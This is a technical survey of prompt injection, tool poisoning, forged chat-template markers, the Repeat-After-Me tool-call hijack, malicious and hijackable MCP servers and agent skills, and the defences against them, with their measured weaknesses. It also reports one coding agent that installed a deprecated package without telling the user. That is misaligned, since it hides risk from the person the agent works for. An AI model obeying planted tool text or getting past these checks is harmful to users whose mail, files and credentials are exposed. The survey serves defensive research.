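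An attacker can use the missed markers to close the real tool result and open a fake one. On the four models tested, this attack's success rates were 18 to 51 points lower than those of a forged system turn. Reserved tokens still raised its success rates by 9 to 20 points, so the option leaves some of the risk in tool results, which carry outside text.

A more thorough fix is to tokenize outside text separately, using a copy of the tokenizer that cannot produce reserved tokens. This did not change any of the 545 ordinary AgentDojo tool results that Zhan and colleagues checked. The deployer needs to know which parts of the prompt came from outside.

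Attackers can adapt to this defence too. The researchers searched more than 100 alternative spellings of the markers for each model. On Llama 3.1, the attack succeeded 98.0% of the time with no defence. With the defence on, the best of six simple respellings succeeded 52.8% of the time, but the search found one that succeeded 92.2% of the time by replacing each marker with an ordinary token that has a similar vector. On all four models, the best spelling's success rate was within 12.2 percentage points of the undefended rate. The search used the models' own vectors, which anyone can read when the weights are public.

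These experiments cover only open models that an organisation runs on its own servers. A hosted service may already reject or re-encode reserved markers. The closed-model results in *ChatInject* and Phantom therefore do not show whether the borrowed markers worked as reserved tokens or just as familiar-looking text.

### A repeated line becomes a call

The Repeat-After-Me attack, which Ananto and colleagues described in October 2026, exploits the way software handles the model's output. Suppose someone asks the Oslo agent to repeat a line exactly, and the line is a correctly formatted call to `get_weather` for Bergen. When the model repeats the line, the software recognises a function call and fetches the weather in Bergen instead of displaying the text.

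The result is harmless if the line calls a weather tool, but if it calls `send_email`, whoever wrote the line has chosen both the recipient and the message.

The published transcript shows Llama 3.1 8B with two dummy tools that had alarming names but did nothing. The system prompt told the model to decline dangerous requests. When the user asked it to repeat a call to one of the tools, the model declined but included the call in its explanation, and no tool ran. The user asked again, described the request as hypothetical, and told the model to output only the quoted text. This time the tool ran with the exact argument the user had supplied. The model then wrote that it could not help with such a request.

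The model's own call had already run when it refused, but someone who read only its replies would think the agent had refused twice. In control-flow hijacking, by contrast, one agent refused and the others still acted.

### Which software recognised the call

In the test, Ollama served the model and LangGraph, an agent framework, ran the tools. Ananto and colleagues write that LangGraph parsed the call out of the model's text, but their transcript leaves this uncertain. The model's text is empty when the call appears in the transcript. If LangGraph had found the call in ordinary text, the transcript would probably still show that text. Ollama may have extracted the call first and passed it to LangGraph in structured form.

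LangGraph ran the call without checking whether it should go ahead. Ananto and colleagues reported the missing check to LangGraph's maintainers.

The options for a fix depend on which program parses the text. If the serving program converts it into a tool call, the agent framework may never receive the original wording, in which case it can't check for signs of copying. It can still check whether the user has authorised the call before running it.

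The empty text also makes it unclear whether the model copied the line as asked or treated the request as a reason to call the tool, since both would produce the same log. The danger is similar in either case, but a parser that could recognise quotations would help only if the model was copying.

Ananto and colleagues reproduced the behaviour in six frameworks: LangGraph, Microsoft Agent Framework, Google's Agent Development Kit, AutoGen, Strands and CrewAI. The weakness is therefore not unique to LangGraph. But they give no success rates and report no test on a leading current model. Their one detailed transcript uses a small model from 2024.

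They also report no test of an indirect version, although their threat model includes retrieved content. The attacker in the transcript is the user. A user who is already allowed to run a tool gains little by getting the model to repeat a call to it. The attack matters more if only the model's refusals kept the user from running the tool.

An indirect version is plausible. A user might ask an agent to quote the last line of a support ticket word for word, and a stranger could have written that line as a function call. Whether the call runs would probably depend on the format of the reply. In the transcript, the call did not run inside a longer reply, so an agent that adds a few words of its own might avoid the problem.

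Reserved tokens could also affect whether a parser accepts a copied call. The call in the transcript was bare JSON, which any model can copy. Other models begin each call with a special marker, but they might copy that marker as ordinary subwords. A parser that looks for the reserved token would then ignore the copy, while one that looks for the marker's text would accept it. None of these studies tested this.

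### Tools that trust their arguments

Ananto and colleagues also used their fuzzer, ToFu, to test whether tools treat their arguments as untrusted. A fuzzer finds bugs by trying large numbers of unusual inputs. Ordinary fuzzers mostly look for crashes, so they can miss a file tool that opens a forbidden file and returns normally.

ToFu therefore takes the expected behavior from the tool description. If the description limits paths to the user's workspace, a path outside it should fail. A language model reads the description, chooses suitable checks from a set of 74, and writes about 11 starting inputs. The fuzzer then varies those inputs for 60 seconds per tool.

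Ordinary code decides whether a check has failed. In one kind of check, V(x) means that input x breaks the rule and T(x) is the tool's response. ToFu reports a possible bug when

V(x) ∧ ¬Reject(T(x))

That is, the tool did not reject a forbidden input. ToFu can also track which files a Python tool opens and which addresses it contacts.

One tool that ToFu tested takes a screenshot of a web page. Its description lists the page's address as the input, but the code passes any valid address to a browser. When ToFu supplied the address of a file on the server's disk, the tool returned a screenshot of the file's contents. Nothing crashed, and the argument was valid under the schema.

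ToFu flagged 508 possible bugs on the 273 servers. Manual review removed 103 that were not real vulnerabilities and 152 duplicates, leaving 253 verified bugs in 118 servers, or 43% of those tested. The bugs differ widely in severity:

| Type of bug | Verified bugs |
|---|---|
| The tool returns dangerous text without making it safe to display | 115 |
| The tool reads or writes files outside the permitted area | 64 |
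| An argument can insert false entries in a log | 58 |
| The tool connects to addresses it should not reach | 7 |
| The tool can send out private data | 5 |
| An argument can run a command on the computer | 3 |
| The tool leaves a temporary file behind | 1 |

The display and log problems make up 68% of the total and often do limited harm by themselves. The 64 file bugs are more worrying because an attacker who controls the path may be able to read private files.

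The rate of about one affected tool in ten counts many tools that ToFu could not run. Only about 1,500 of the 3,405 tools ran in each of the team's three full test runs, and probably more than a fifth of those had a verified bug. The servers are not a random sample, because each had at least ten stars on GitHub and most of those that needed an outside account dropped out.

ToFu also misses some bugs. In a separate review of the same servers, Claude Sonnet 5 flagged 119, including 71 of ToFu's 118. Some of its other findings may be false alarms, but it also flagged tools that ToFu could not test because they needed a login.

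ToFu sends bad arguments straight to the tools without a model, so its results show what could happen once such an argument arrives, but not how often an attacker could get a model to write one. Another program in the comparison, VIPER-MCP, has a model call the tools and confirmed working attacks on only 11 servers. On one server where ToFu had found a bug, VIPER-MCP's model called the tool with a harmless public web address and so never triggered it.

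During testing, the bad arguments caused one server to delete files outside its workspace, another to close terminal sessions it had not opened, and a third to start processes without limit.

Many of these tools appear to rely on the model to keep dangerous values out. That is unsafe because forged markers and repeated calls can both make the model pass on a value that an attacker wrote. A tool can reject some of these values itself, such as a path outside its folder or a URL that is not a web page. But `send_email` can't detect an attack this way, because the attacker's email address is as valid as the user's.

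## Late 2025 and 2026: hostile and hijacked servers in public registries

In September 2025, the security company Koi reported that `postmark-mcp`, an MCP server on the public npm registry, was changing where its users' email went after the model had written a correct call. Koi called it the first real-world sighting of a malicious MCP server.

### One added line

Postmark sends email for other companies' software. It has an official MCP server on GitHub, but Postmark's *Security Alert* states that the company had not published it on npm. A developer called "phanpak" uploaded a copy there under the same name on 15 September 2025, according to The Hacker News (2025). The first fifteen versions worked normally. Version 1.0.16 added one line of code that blind-copied every email to the developer.

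If the Oslo agent had used this server, the model would have written a call with the user's own address, and the user would have seen only that address when approving it, because the server added the second recipient afterwards. A client that pinned the tool's description would not have detected the change either, because only the code changed. Some users probably received the new version without choosing it. Li and Gao note that `npx`, npm's launcher, fetches the newest release on every run if the configuration asks for "latest".

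The amount of stolen mail is unknown. Koi guessed 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day, assuming 1,500 downloads a week, 20% of them in active use, and 10 to 50 emails a day from each. This estimate treats every active download as a separate organisation. The Hacker News reports only 1,643 downloads across all versions, so a rate of 1,500 a week can't have lasted long. Anyone who stayed on an earlier version was safe. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), an entry in a public database of malicious packages, appeared on 26 September, eleven days after the upload.

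The developer deleted the package from npm without explanation after Koi contacted him. Installed copies kept working and sending him mail.

### Taking over an existing entry

An attacker who takes over an established server also gets its users, whereas the developer of `postmark-mcp` had to attract users to a new package. Li and Gao looked for servers that could be taken over among the 67,057 they collected in June and July 2025. Four decentralised registries, which only link to files held elsewhere, listed 52,539 of them, and over 99% of those links led to GitHub. Whoever controls the GitHub address therefore controls what the registry's users install. npm and Smithery store the files themselves, so they don't have this weakness.

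There were three ways to gain control of an address:

- Leaked credentials. On mcp.so, developers can post a sample configuration for their server. The site's template included a GitHub access token, and some developers filled in their own. Li and Gao found nine tokens in 5,659 configurations, five of which still worked. An attacker could have used one to rewrite the developer's tool descriptions. The site did not answer their report, but a later check found only one token, which had expired.
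- Reclaimed account names. When a developer deletes a GitHub account, the name becomes available to anyone after 90 days. An attacker can register it and create a new server at the old address, where the registry still sends people.
- Redirected links. When a developer renames an account, GitHub forwards the old links to the new address, but anyone can register the old name. If an attacker does so and recreates the server there, the forwarding stops and the old link opens the attacker's version.

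The table counts the entries in each registry that an attacker could have hijacked through an account name:

| Registry | All entries at risk | Deleted account, name available | Renamed account, old name available |
|---|---|---|---|
| mcp.so | 209 | 111 | 98 |
| MCP Store | 160 | 5 | 155 |
| MCP Market | 145 | 95 | 50 |
| Pulse MCP | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| All four | 516 | 212 | 304 |

The total of 516 is about 1% of the entries in these registries. Some servers probably appear more than once, because different entries can link to the same files. Li and Gao checked whether the names were free but registered none of them, so these are opportunities for hijacking, not actual hijacks.

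Removing dead links would deal with the deleted accounts but not the renamed ones, whose links still work. Only 0.18% of MCP Store's links were dead, yet it had more redirected entries at risk than the other three registries combined. In 139 cases, the developer had listed the server again under the new account name, leaving two entries with the same name, one of which an attacker could take over.

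Web domains can lapse in the same way. Infosecurity Magazine's *MCP Is Creating Major Governance Gaps, Researchers Warn* describes an OX Security study of 15,465 servers from three registries, including the official one. More than 2% of their 5,095 hostnames no longer led anywhere, and some were for sale. A buyer could put a hostile server at an address that agents were already configured to use.

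An attacker may also get in through the packages a server depends on. Help Net Security's *Your pinned MCP server may not be as pinned as you think* (2026) describes a server whose administrator had pinned it to one release. Over five weeks, it ran with 15 different sets of supporting packages because its launcher downloaded them again whenever it rebuilt the server's environment. In June 2026, a worm on PyPI, the public registry for Python packages, infected MCP-themed packages and tried to steal the keys of AI coding assistants. A hijacked release may be online for only minutes or hours, so frequent rebuilding makes a server more likely to install one.

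Coding agents had a similar weakness in how they installed plugins. *Plugin4Shell*, by the security company AIR, describes how an attacker could swap a trusted plugin for a malicious one in Claude Code, Codex, Copilot and Gemini. The agents installed the replacement automatically, even when they had pinned the plugin to a particular version of its code.

### Flawed code and suspicious descriptions

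Li and Gao also built a scanner, MCPInspect, which flagged 833 servers from the four decentralised registries as containing exploitable code. In one example, a charting tool passed its argument straight to a Python function that runs text as code, so anyone who could influence the argument could run commands. The researchers checked 41 of the flagged servers by hand and found four false alarms.

MCPInspect flagged only 18 servers for suspicious tool descriptions. Most were demonstrations, including one for teaching people about insecure servers. Another five had descriptions with instructions to use a second tool, apparently without bad intent. For example, the description of a tool that listed emails included an instruction to clear them from the inbox with another tool afterwards. If an agent has two tools with the second tool's name, it might run the wrong one. Li and Gao saw this happen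 in Cursor, which always ran whichever tool came first in its list, even when the model had selected the other.

The scanner's method may have kept the number low. It looked for variations on "ignore previous instruction" and for labels such as "important". A false rule in ordinary language, like the one about archiving email in the Oslo example, would pass the scan.

### OX Security's survey

A much larger survey followed in November 2026. OX Security examined 542,207 open-source components between July and October, drawn from npm, PyPI, MCP servers and agent skills, which are packages of instructions for agents. OX sells products that protect against these threats, so it benefits if companies find the results alarming. Infosecurity Magazine reports these figures:

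| Finding | Share | Share of what |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection or tool poisoning | 22% | Flagged MCP servers |
| Code that runs on installation or import | 16% | Flagged MCP servers |
| Identifiable source owner | 70% | MCP servers, but unclear whether all or only flagged ones |
| Runs on the publisher's own infrastructure | 67% | Not stated |
| Malicious in the first version seen | 82% | Not stated, but presumably servers judged malicious |

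OX's 22% and Li and Gao's 18 servers come from different groups of servers. OX's figure covers only servers that it had already flagged for some reason, while Li and Gao counted suspicious descriptions among all the servers they could analyse. Their paper gives a combined total of 31,058 for the four registries, which would make the rate about 0.06%. That percentage is approximate because the paper calls the 31,058 "tools" but uses them to calculate rates for servers.

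In a hypothetical survey that flags 200 of 20,000 servers, if 22% of the flagged servers contain injections, that is 44 servers, or 0.22% of the total. OX's overall rate could be higher or lower, depending on how many servers it flagged. The surveys also took place a year apart, covered different collections and used different tests, so they provide no evidence that poisoning rose from 0.06% to 22%.

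Comparing versions could catch `postmark-mcp`, which had fifteen clean releases, but the 82% figure suggests that most of the malicious servers in OX's survey had no clean version to compare. The 67% figure matters because outsiders can't confirm that a server hosted on its publisher's machines runs the published code. *Exposed by Design* (2026) likewise warns that working servers may differ substantially from their registry entries.

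### When the code does something else

A scanner could look for hidden behaviour by comparing each tool's description with its code. That might have caught `postmark-mcp`, whose description did not mention a second recipient. Shi and colleagues studied 19,200 tools and found a mismatch in 9.93%. Of the 2,214 servers, 775 (35%) had at least one inconsistent tool, but 183 servers accounted for 60% of the mismatches.

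About three quarters of the mismatches concerned what the tool did, and the rest were undeclared side effects. One tool was described as asking for approval before placing an order on an exchange, but its code placed the order immediately. Another was described as converting PDF files locally, but it uploaded them to an outside service. Either mismatch could be careless work or deliberate deception, and it may not be possible to tell which from the code alone.

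The 9.93% inconsistency rate is probably too low. It includes 2,170 tools with no description to check, and without them the rate is 11.2%. The team's checker also missed some mismatches. People reviewed 200 tools that it had passed as consistent and found five that were not. If that 2.5% applied to all 15,123 tools it passed, it would have missed about 380. Allowing for its false alarms as well, roughly 13% of the tools with descriptions would be inconsistent.

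By the same calculation, the checker would have detected about 83% of real mismatches in the full collection. Shi's team reports 97%, but the checker had already flagged half of the 400 tools in its test sample.

Existing security scanners missed most of these mismatches. Agent Scan, which is made for agent tools, flagged 50 of the 197 in the test, MCP-Shield flagged 21, and the general code scanner Semgrep flagged five. The comparison favours the team's own checker, because that checker had already detected 192 of the 197. The results are still reasonable evidence that scanners built to find dangerous code or hidden commands often miss a false description.

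### Malicious skills

An agent skill is a set of written instructions, sometimes with code, that an agent loads for a particular kind of task. Like a tool description, it enters the model's context. But a skill is supposed to contain instructions, so a scanner can't treat it as suspicious just because it has them.

Many of the known cases involve OpenClaw, a personal AI assistant whose users share skills through a public registry called ClawHub. Help Net Security's *Over 575 malicious OpenClaw skills delivered malware to Windows and macOS* (2026) reports that the security company Acronis found these skills posing as utilities. The skills installed programs that stole information, mined cryptocurrency or gave an attacker access to the computer.

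Estimates of how common malicious skills are depend on what a survey counts. The security company Snyk found at least one flaw in 1,467 skills, or 36.82% of those it audited, but it counted passwords and keys left in the text as flaws. Its reviewers confirmed 76 malicious payloads. If each came from a different skill, about 2% of the audited skills were malicious.

*Technical Report* (2026) describes a related effort to define the threats, in which researchers reviewed hundreds of skills by hand and wrote eight security policies to cover the harmful or risky behaviour they saw.

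Skills can hide an attack differently from MCP servers. In OX's survey, 26% of the skills contained prompt injection or tool poisoning, 44% told the agent to send data out, and none ran code on installation. These percentages probably refer to flagged skills, as the MCP figures do. An attacker who can instruct the agent has less need for code that runs on installation, because the agent can run commands with permissions it already has.

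The cause of an attack may also be harder to trace. Help Net Security's *One in four MCP servers opens AI agent security to code execution* (2026) explains that logs can record an agent loading a skill and later deleting a file, but not whether the skill's instructions caused the deletion. The article describes an analysis by Noma Security, which also argued that skills resist rug pulls because they are usually static files that people update by hand.

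In August 2026, TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* described skills that attackers had cloned and later altered to steal credentials. One family had 1.7 million downloads, according to Zenity Labs. That figure doesn't measure the number of victims, since someone who kept an early, harmless copy might have been safe.

### Scanners that disagree

ClawHub shows results from several scanners, so researchers can compare them. *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026) examines VirusTotal, SkillSpector (a scanner made for skills) and a static code analyser. Of the 35,600 entries that at least one scanner flagged, 81.9% were flagged by only one, and 468 (1.3%) were flagged by all three.

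Some agreement would occur by chance, particularly on the many skills that nobody flags. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If pₒ is the share of entries on which two scanners agree, and pₑ is the share expected by chance, then

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Two scanners that each flagged 20% of all skills at random would both flag 4% and both pass 64%, so they would agree on 68%. If two real scanners that flagged skills at the same rate agreed on 70%, their kappa would be only (0.70 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.06. Every pair of ClawHub scanners had a kappa between 0.045 and 0.082.

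The scanners look for different things. VirusTotal flagged 72.8% of the skills that ClawHub judged malicious, while SkillSpector flagged 6.8%. ClawHub's verdicts may draw on some of the same scans, so these figures can't establish which scanner is better.

A later study, *After the Party* (2026), replaced SkillSpector with a scanner that uses a language model. The three scanners disagreed about 23,702 of 61,990 listings, or 38%. Much of the disagreement probably comes from different thresholds for suspicion. The language-model scanner labelled 22,862 listings suspicious but only one malicious, and the study counted both labels as flags.

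To measure accuracy, researchers need skills whose status they already know. *MaliciousSkillBench* (2026) tests three existing scanners and a simple classifier that its researchers trained to recognise patterns of words. The test skills came from sources that the classifier had not seen in training. The last column below is a calculation for a registry in which 1% of skills are malicious:

| Detector | Malicious skills caught | Harmless skills flagged | Share of flagged skills that would be malicious |
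|---|---|---|---|
| Word classifier | 95.6% | 62.4% | 1.5% |
| SkillFortify | 25.3% | 49.9% | 0.5% |
| Cisco's scanner | 2.5% | 1.1% | 2.2% |
| SkillSpector | 0% | 0.6% | 0% |

If π is the share of skills that are malicious, r the share of those that the detector catches, and f the share of harmless skills it flags, the last column is

πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

In a registry of 10,000 skills, 100 of them malicious, the word classifier would catch about 96 of the malicious ones, but a reviewer would have to separate them from more than 6,000 false alarms. Cisco's scanner would produce only about 110 false alarms but would miss 97 or 98 of the malicious skills. A registry could not safely use any of these detectors alone to decide what to publish.

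Scanners for MCP servers have similar problems. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026), a census of servers that change but keep their names, reports that 56% of the warnings sampled from its scanner were correct. One person judged the sample and counted undecidable cases as false alarms, so the true figure could be higher. The sample also contained equal numbers of seven kinds of warning, which may not reflect how often each occurs. The same reviewer found real problems in only two of 120 files that the scanner had passed.

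*On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) tests Cisco's MCP scanner, which reads a server's tool list before the agent runs, on servers that researchers had tampered with. The paper concludes that the scanner can't replace a detector trained on evidence of what the server does. A server that hides its attack in the code can publish a harmless-looking tool list, as `postmark-mcp` could have done.

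### Identity checks and removal

The official MCP Registry relies mainly on checking that a publisher controls the GitHub account or web domain behind a server's name, and on delisting servers after complaints.

These rules would have stopped phanpak from using a name tied to Postmark's domain or GitHub account. He could still have listed the server under his own domain or account, and a user might not have noticed the difference. Names are often ambiguous even when nobody is trying to deceive. Li and Gao found 408 groups of MCP packages on npm whose names differed only in an added word such as "mcp" or "server", and in 80.6% of the groups the packages had different maintainers.

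The security company Island argues that proof of domain control is a weak signal because it doesn't show where the code came from or whether anyone reviewed it. The proof can also go out of date. Someone who buys a lapsed domain could presumably pass the same check as the original owner.

Other registries may check even less. In research for its April 2026 disclosure, OX Security submitted a malicious server to 11 marketplaces. Nine accepted it without review, and GitHub's managed registry blocked it. According to The Hacker News' *Welcome to the Jungle* (2026), OX's later study of 15,465 servers found no marketplace vetting across them. That finding is hard to reconcile with the earlier block, because GitHub's registry was one of the three the study covered.

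Delisting a server stops new users from finding it in that registry, but it doesn't delete the package from npm or stop the copies already running. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched* (2026) explains that npm lets owners remove a package only if it had fewer than 300 downloads in the past week, it has one owner, and no other public package depends on it. Under that rule, phanpak would have needed an exception from npm to delete `postmark-mcp` if the package really had 1,500 downloads a week.

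The rule also keeps abandoned servers available. The security company Glow Labs found coding agents installing old MCP servers whose maintainers stopped fixing them in May 2025. One had a flaw that let injected text run any command on the user's computer, though Glow had seen no attacks using it. In 98% of the sessions Glow studied, the package's name seems to have come from the agent's training data. One agent looked the package up, read that it was deprecated, and installed it without telling the user. Glow examined only sessions in which an agent suggested or installed such a server, so the 98% does not show how often agents make this mistake.

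An agent can try to use a server even after the user has removed it. Li and Gao demonstrated this by removing a server and reopening an old conversation. The application no longer included the server's tools in the list it sent to the model, but the conversation history still contained their names. When no tool on the current list was suitable, the model sometimes chose one from the history, and the application tried to run it.

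The call then failed, and the error went back to the model, which sometimes chose the wrong tool as a replacement. Of the four applications tested, Windsurf had this problem least often and Cline most often. The failed call does no harm by itself, but the same call could be dangerous if a hostile server later offered a tool with that name. Li and Gao did not test that case.

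## 2024 to 2026: defences in the model, the orchestrator and the registry

Registry checks miss many hostile entries, and attackers also plant text in web pages, emails and files that no registry controls. Developers therefore need defences that still work after hostile text reaches the agent. In 2024, most work on these defences focused on training models to ignore hostile text. By 2026, much of it had shifted to software that checks function calls before running them, because attackers who studied the trained models could usually get past the training.

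### Training the model

Instruction-hierarchy training, StruQ and SecAlign all teach a model to favour legitimate instructions over instructions in outside text. StruQ trains on examples where the right answer ignores an instruction in the data. SecAlign trains the model to prefer an answer that does the user's task over one that obeys the injection, given the same injected input.

This protection comes with the model, so developers have no rules to write, and it covers every tool at once. It also works well against known attacks on tool results. In *ClawGuard*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) tested five leading models with no added defence on three benchmarks of web and local content, including InjecAgent and AgentDojo. The models resisted at least 92.78% of the attacks. However, they resisted only 62.10% of MCPTox's poisoned tool descriptions on average, and 56.67% of attacks hidden in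 skills. A model needs tool descriptions and skills to do its job, so it can't ignore them.

Some newer models, such as Claude Fable 5, resisted almost every poisoned description in Shaikh and Montaruli's test. But all these results come from fixed sets of attacks.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, measured what happens when the attacker does adapt. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and attacked 12 published defences. In their automated attacks, a program writes candidate texts, scores how close each came to success, and uses the best ones to write the next batch. These are some of the results:

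| Defence | How it works | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks trusted text with delimiters | Over 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the outside text | Over 95% |
| StruQ | Trains the model to ignore orders in data | Every case tested |
| Meta SecAlign | Trains the model to prefer safe answers | 96% |
| PIGuard | Uses a separate model to detect injections | 71% |
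| MELON | Runs the agent again without the user's request and looks for the same calls | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

Meta SecAlign had reported that AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded 2% of the time, and the rates for Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching had been as low as 1%. The rows can't be used to rank the defences because the tests differed. The StruQ test, for example, involved no tools and only measured whether the model would print a phrase chosen by the attacker. The Meta SecAlign test used AgentDojo's agents, so it is better evidence about function calls.

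The automated attackers had plenty of computing power and detailed feedback, including a detector's confidence score in some tests. A stranger posting a comment on a web page has neither. But the more than 500 people in a contest run by Nasr and colleagues did better than the automated attackers with less feedback. On a subset of scenarios, they collectively beat every defence, while the automated search succeeded 69% of the time.

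Training is still useful because it stops most attacks an agent is likely to meet by chance, but it can't set an upper limit on what a determined attacker will achieve. It also offers little protection against text that contains no instructions, as ToolHijacker showed against both StruQ and SecAlign. A developer whose agent can send money needs a limit that holds even when an attack on the model succeeds.

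### Fixing the calls before reading the data

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues started from that assumption in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025). Their principle is that once an agent has read outside text, the text must not be able to trigger an action with consequences. One of their patterns, plan-then-execute, handles the Oslo request like this:

1. The model reads the user's request and the tool descriptions, but no outside data.
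2. It writes a plan to call `get_weather` for Oslo and then `send_email` to the user's address, with the weather report as the body.
3. The orchestrator fixes this plan.
4. The weather service returns "3 °C, light rain" and an order to copy the forecast to a second address.
5. The orchestrator puts all of that text into the body and sends it to the user.

In short, the plan is

x = get_weather("Oslo"); send_email(user's address, x)

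The untrusted value x fills an argument, but it can't determine which function the agent calls, add another call or change the recipient. The user receives an odd email, but no other address receives anything. A false temperature would still get through, because the pattern protects the agent's actions but doesn't check whether its data is true.

Some tasks need a model to read the outside text, for example to shorten a long forecast. The dual-LLM pattern gives that job to a second model with no tools. The first model, which plans the calls, never sees the second model's answer and refers to it only by a label such as x.

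CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues described in 2025, combines these ideas and also records where each value came from. Suppose the user asks the agent to send the forecast to the address in `notes.txt`. The plan is fixed, but whoever wrote the file chooses the recipient, and simple plan-then-execute would send the email to any address in it. CaMeL runs the plan in its own interpreter, which records that the address came from a file. A rule can then block the call or require the user's approval.

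Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *VIGIL*, independently tested CaMeL on 949 AgentDojo injections with two models, and no injection succeeded. But CaMeL also reduced the share of tasks the agent completed when there was no attack, from 79.59% to 46.79% on Qwen3-Max and from 65.31% to 30.84% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. An agent with a fixed plan can't easily adapt when a tool fails or a result shows that the task needs another step.

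Poisoned descriptions also get around the fixed plan, because the model reads them before it writes the plan. If the description of `convert_units` contains a false rule about copying email to an archive, the plan itself may include the archive address, and the interpreter will treat that address as trusted. In the same test, direct orders in tool descriptions succeeded against CaMeL about 45% of the time on both models.

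### Checking a plan that can change

Lin and colleagues' defence, VIGIL, lets the agent change its plan but checks each new version before anything runs. They call this "verify-before-commit".

For the Oslo request, a model first derives limits from the user's words alone, such as allowing only a weather lookup and one email to the user. A second step rewrites tool descriptions and results as neutral statements, which should remove the false archive rule. The agent then proposes several sequences of calls without running any. A verifier rejects sequences that break the limits or that the request doesn't require. If a tool returns an error, the agent can propose another sequence, which has to pass the same checks.

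The researchers tested VIGIL on 959 attacks through tool descriptions, results and error messages, in an environment with 496 tools. The "tool attacks" rows below cover these, and the "data attacks" row covers the AgentDojo injections:

| Measure | Qwen3-Max, no defence | Qwen3-Max, CaMeL | Qwen3-Max, VIGIL | Gemini 2.5 Pro, no defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, CaMeL | Gemini 2.5 Pro, VIGIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
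| Tool attacks that succeeded | 73.83% | 25.34% | 8.13% | 58.92% | 27.84% | 11.99% |
| Data attacks that succeeded | 38.88% | 0% | 0.32% | 16.65% | 0% | 0.21% |
| Tasks completed safely under tool attack | 15.95% | 11.68% | 27.53% | 12.93% | 10.74% | 18.46% |
| Tasks completed with no attack | 79.59% | 46.79% | 74.49% | 65.31% | 30.84% | 40.82% |

When there was no attack, VIGIL reduced Qwen3-Max's task completion rate only slightly but reduced Gemini's by about 24 percentage points. Gemini completed more of these tasks (48.98%) with a much simpler defence that chooses the permitted tools from the user's request. Under tool attack, VIGIL more than doubled CaMeL's completion rate on Qwen3-Max but not on Gemini. Even in the best result under attack, the agent failed to complete the task safely almost three times in four.

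Hostile instructions in tool results succeeded against CaMeL in 31% to 33% of cases, although AgentDojo's injections, which also arrive in tool results, never did. This is puzzling because CaMeL's fixed plan should stop a result from adding a call. The attacks may have worked through the arguments of calls already in the plan, or the test setup may have weakened CaMeL.

VIGIL did worst against descriptions that advertised a hostile tool as a better version of an ordinary one. These attacks succeeded 24.02% of the time on Qwen3-Max and 37.99% on Gemini, where CaMeL did about as well as VIGIL. Rewriting a description in neutral language removes orders and urgency, but false claims about useful features survive, as they do in MPMA and ToolHijacker.

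The verifier provides most of the protection. Without it, the success rate of tool attacks on Qwen3-Max rose from 8.13% to 45.05%. But the verifier is itself a language model, so an attacker could try to write text that fools it too. MELON's results are a reason for caution about tests that use only fixed attacks. In the VIGIL tests, AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded against MELON 0.21% of the time on Qwen3-Max, whereas Nasr's adaptive attacks succeeded against it 76% to 95% of the time on another model.

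### Giving each agent less to misuse

Least privilege means giving each agent only the tools and permissions its job requires. The agent that reads the weather needs no email tool, and the agent that sends the forecast may need to email only one address. Ordinary code can enforce these limits even if the model obeys the attacker. In the six-agent study, role limits stopped every out-of-role tool call but did not stop attacks that used a tool the agent was allowed.

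ClawGuard sets narrower limits for each task. It reads the user's request and drafts rules about which tools, files and network addresses the agent may use. The user confirms the rules before the first tool runs, and so before any outside text reaches the agent. Code then checks every tool call. It blocks the call if any part matches a forbidden pattern, allows it if every part is on the permitted list, and otherwise asks the user.

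With these rules, the five models resisted all the attacks in the three web and local benchmarks. Resistance rose from 62.10% to 89.50% on MCPTox, where about one poisoned description in ten still worked, and from 56.67% to 86.67% on the skill attacks. Rules about tools, files and network addresses may be especially likely to miss a call to a permitted tool with one wrong value, such as an extra recipient.

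*SafeHarness* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) can reduce an agent's permissions during a run. It sorts tools into five levels of risk and issues permits that expire after a set time or number of calls. If it detects an attack, it returns to a saved state and lowers the level of risk the agent may take. It checks permissions before consulting a model, so the model doesn't have to judge calls that would be blocked anyway. The full system cut attack success by about 42% on average.

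*Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) builds the same division into a runtime for agents on a user's own machine. The model proposes a call, the host application decides whether to authorise it, and the runtime records the decision. The paper claims no formal guarantee of safety. The record helps an investigator identify which call caused the damage, but it doesn't improve the rule the host uses to authorise calls.

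### Pinning and signing descriptions

Checks on individual calls don't determine which tools the agent should load. *Attested Tool-Server Admission* (Metere, 2026) points out that MCP gives a host no way to define which servers it may use, how sensitive the data they handle may be, or which of their tools are allowed. The paper proposes checking servers before admitting them.

Pinning is a simpler control for tools that the user has already approved. The client stores H(d₀), the hash of the approved description d₀, and accepts a later version dₜ only if

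H(dₜ) = H(d₀)

According to its PyPI page, the free program *mcpseal* works this way. It starts each configured server, stores the hashes in a file that a team can keep with its code, and sits between the client and the server. If a description or schema changes, the program blocks it before the client receives it. It also blocks genuine corrections to descriptions, so somebody has to review each update.

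A digital signature shows who published a tool description. *ETDI* (Bhatt, Narajala and Habler, 2025) combines proof of identity with definitions that can't change within a version. *MCPS* (Sharif, 2026), one developer's draft that has not been adopted as a standard, proposes wrapping MCP messages in a layer that signs each message and protects tool definitions.

Neither method determines whether the text is safe:

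| What happens | Pinned hash | Publisher's signature |
|---|---|---|
| The publisher changes an approved description | Blocks the new text | Accepts it if the publisher signed it |
| Someone else alters the text in transit | Blocks it | Rejects it |
| The publisher changes the code but not the description | Detects nothing | Detects nothing unless it covers the code |
| The description was hostile when the user approved it | Accepts it every time | Accepts it |

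In the last row, d₀ is itself the hostile text. Its hash will match as long as the attacker doesn't change the text, so pinning preserves the attack. This is a serious gap because most of the malicious servers in OX Security's survey seem to have been hostile from the first version the company saw. Pinning works best after a careful first review, but it doesn't make that review easier.

### Permissions that expire

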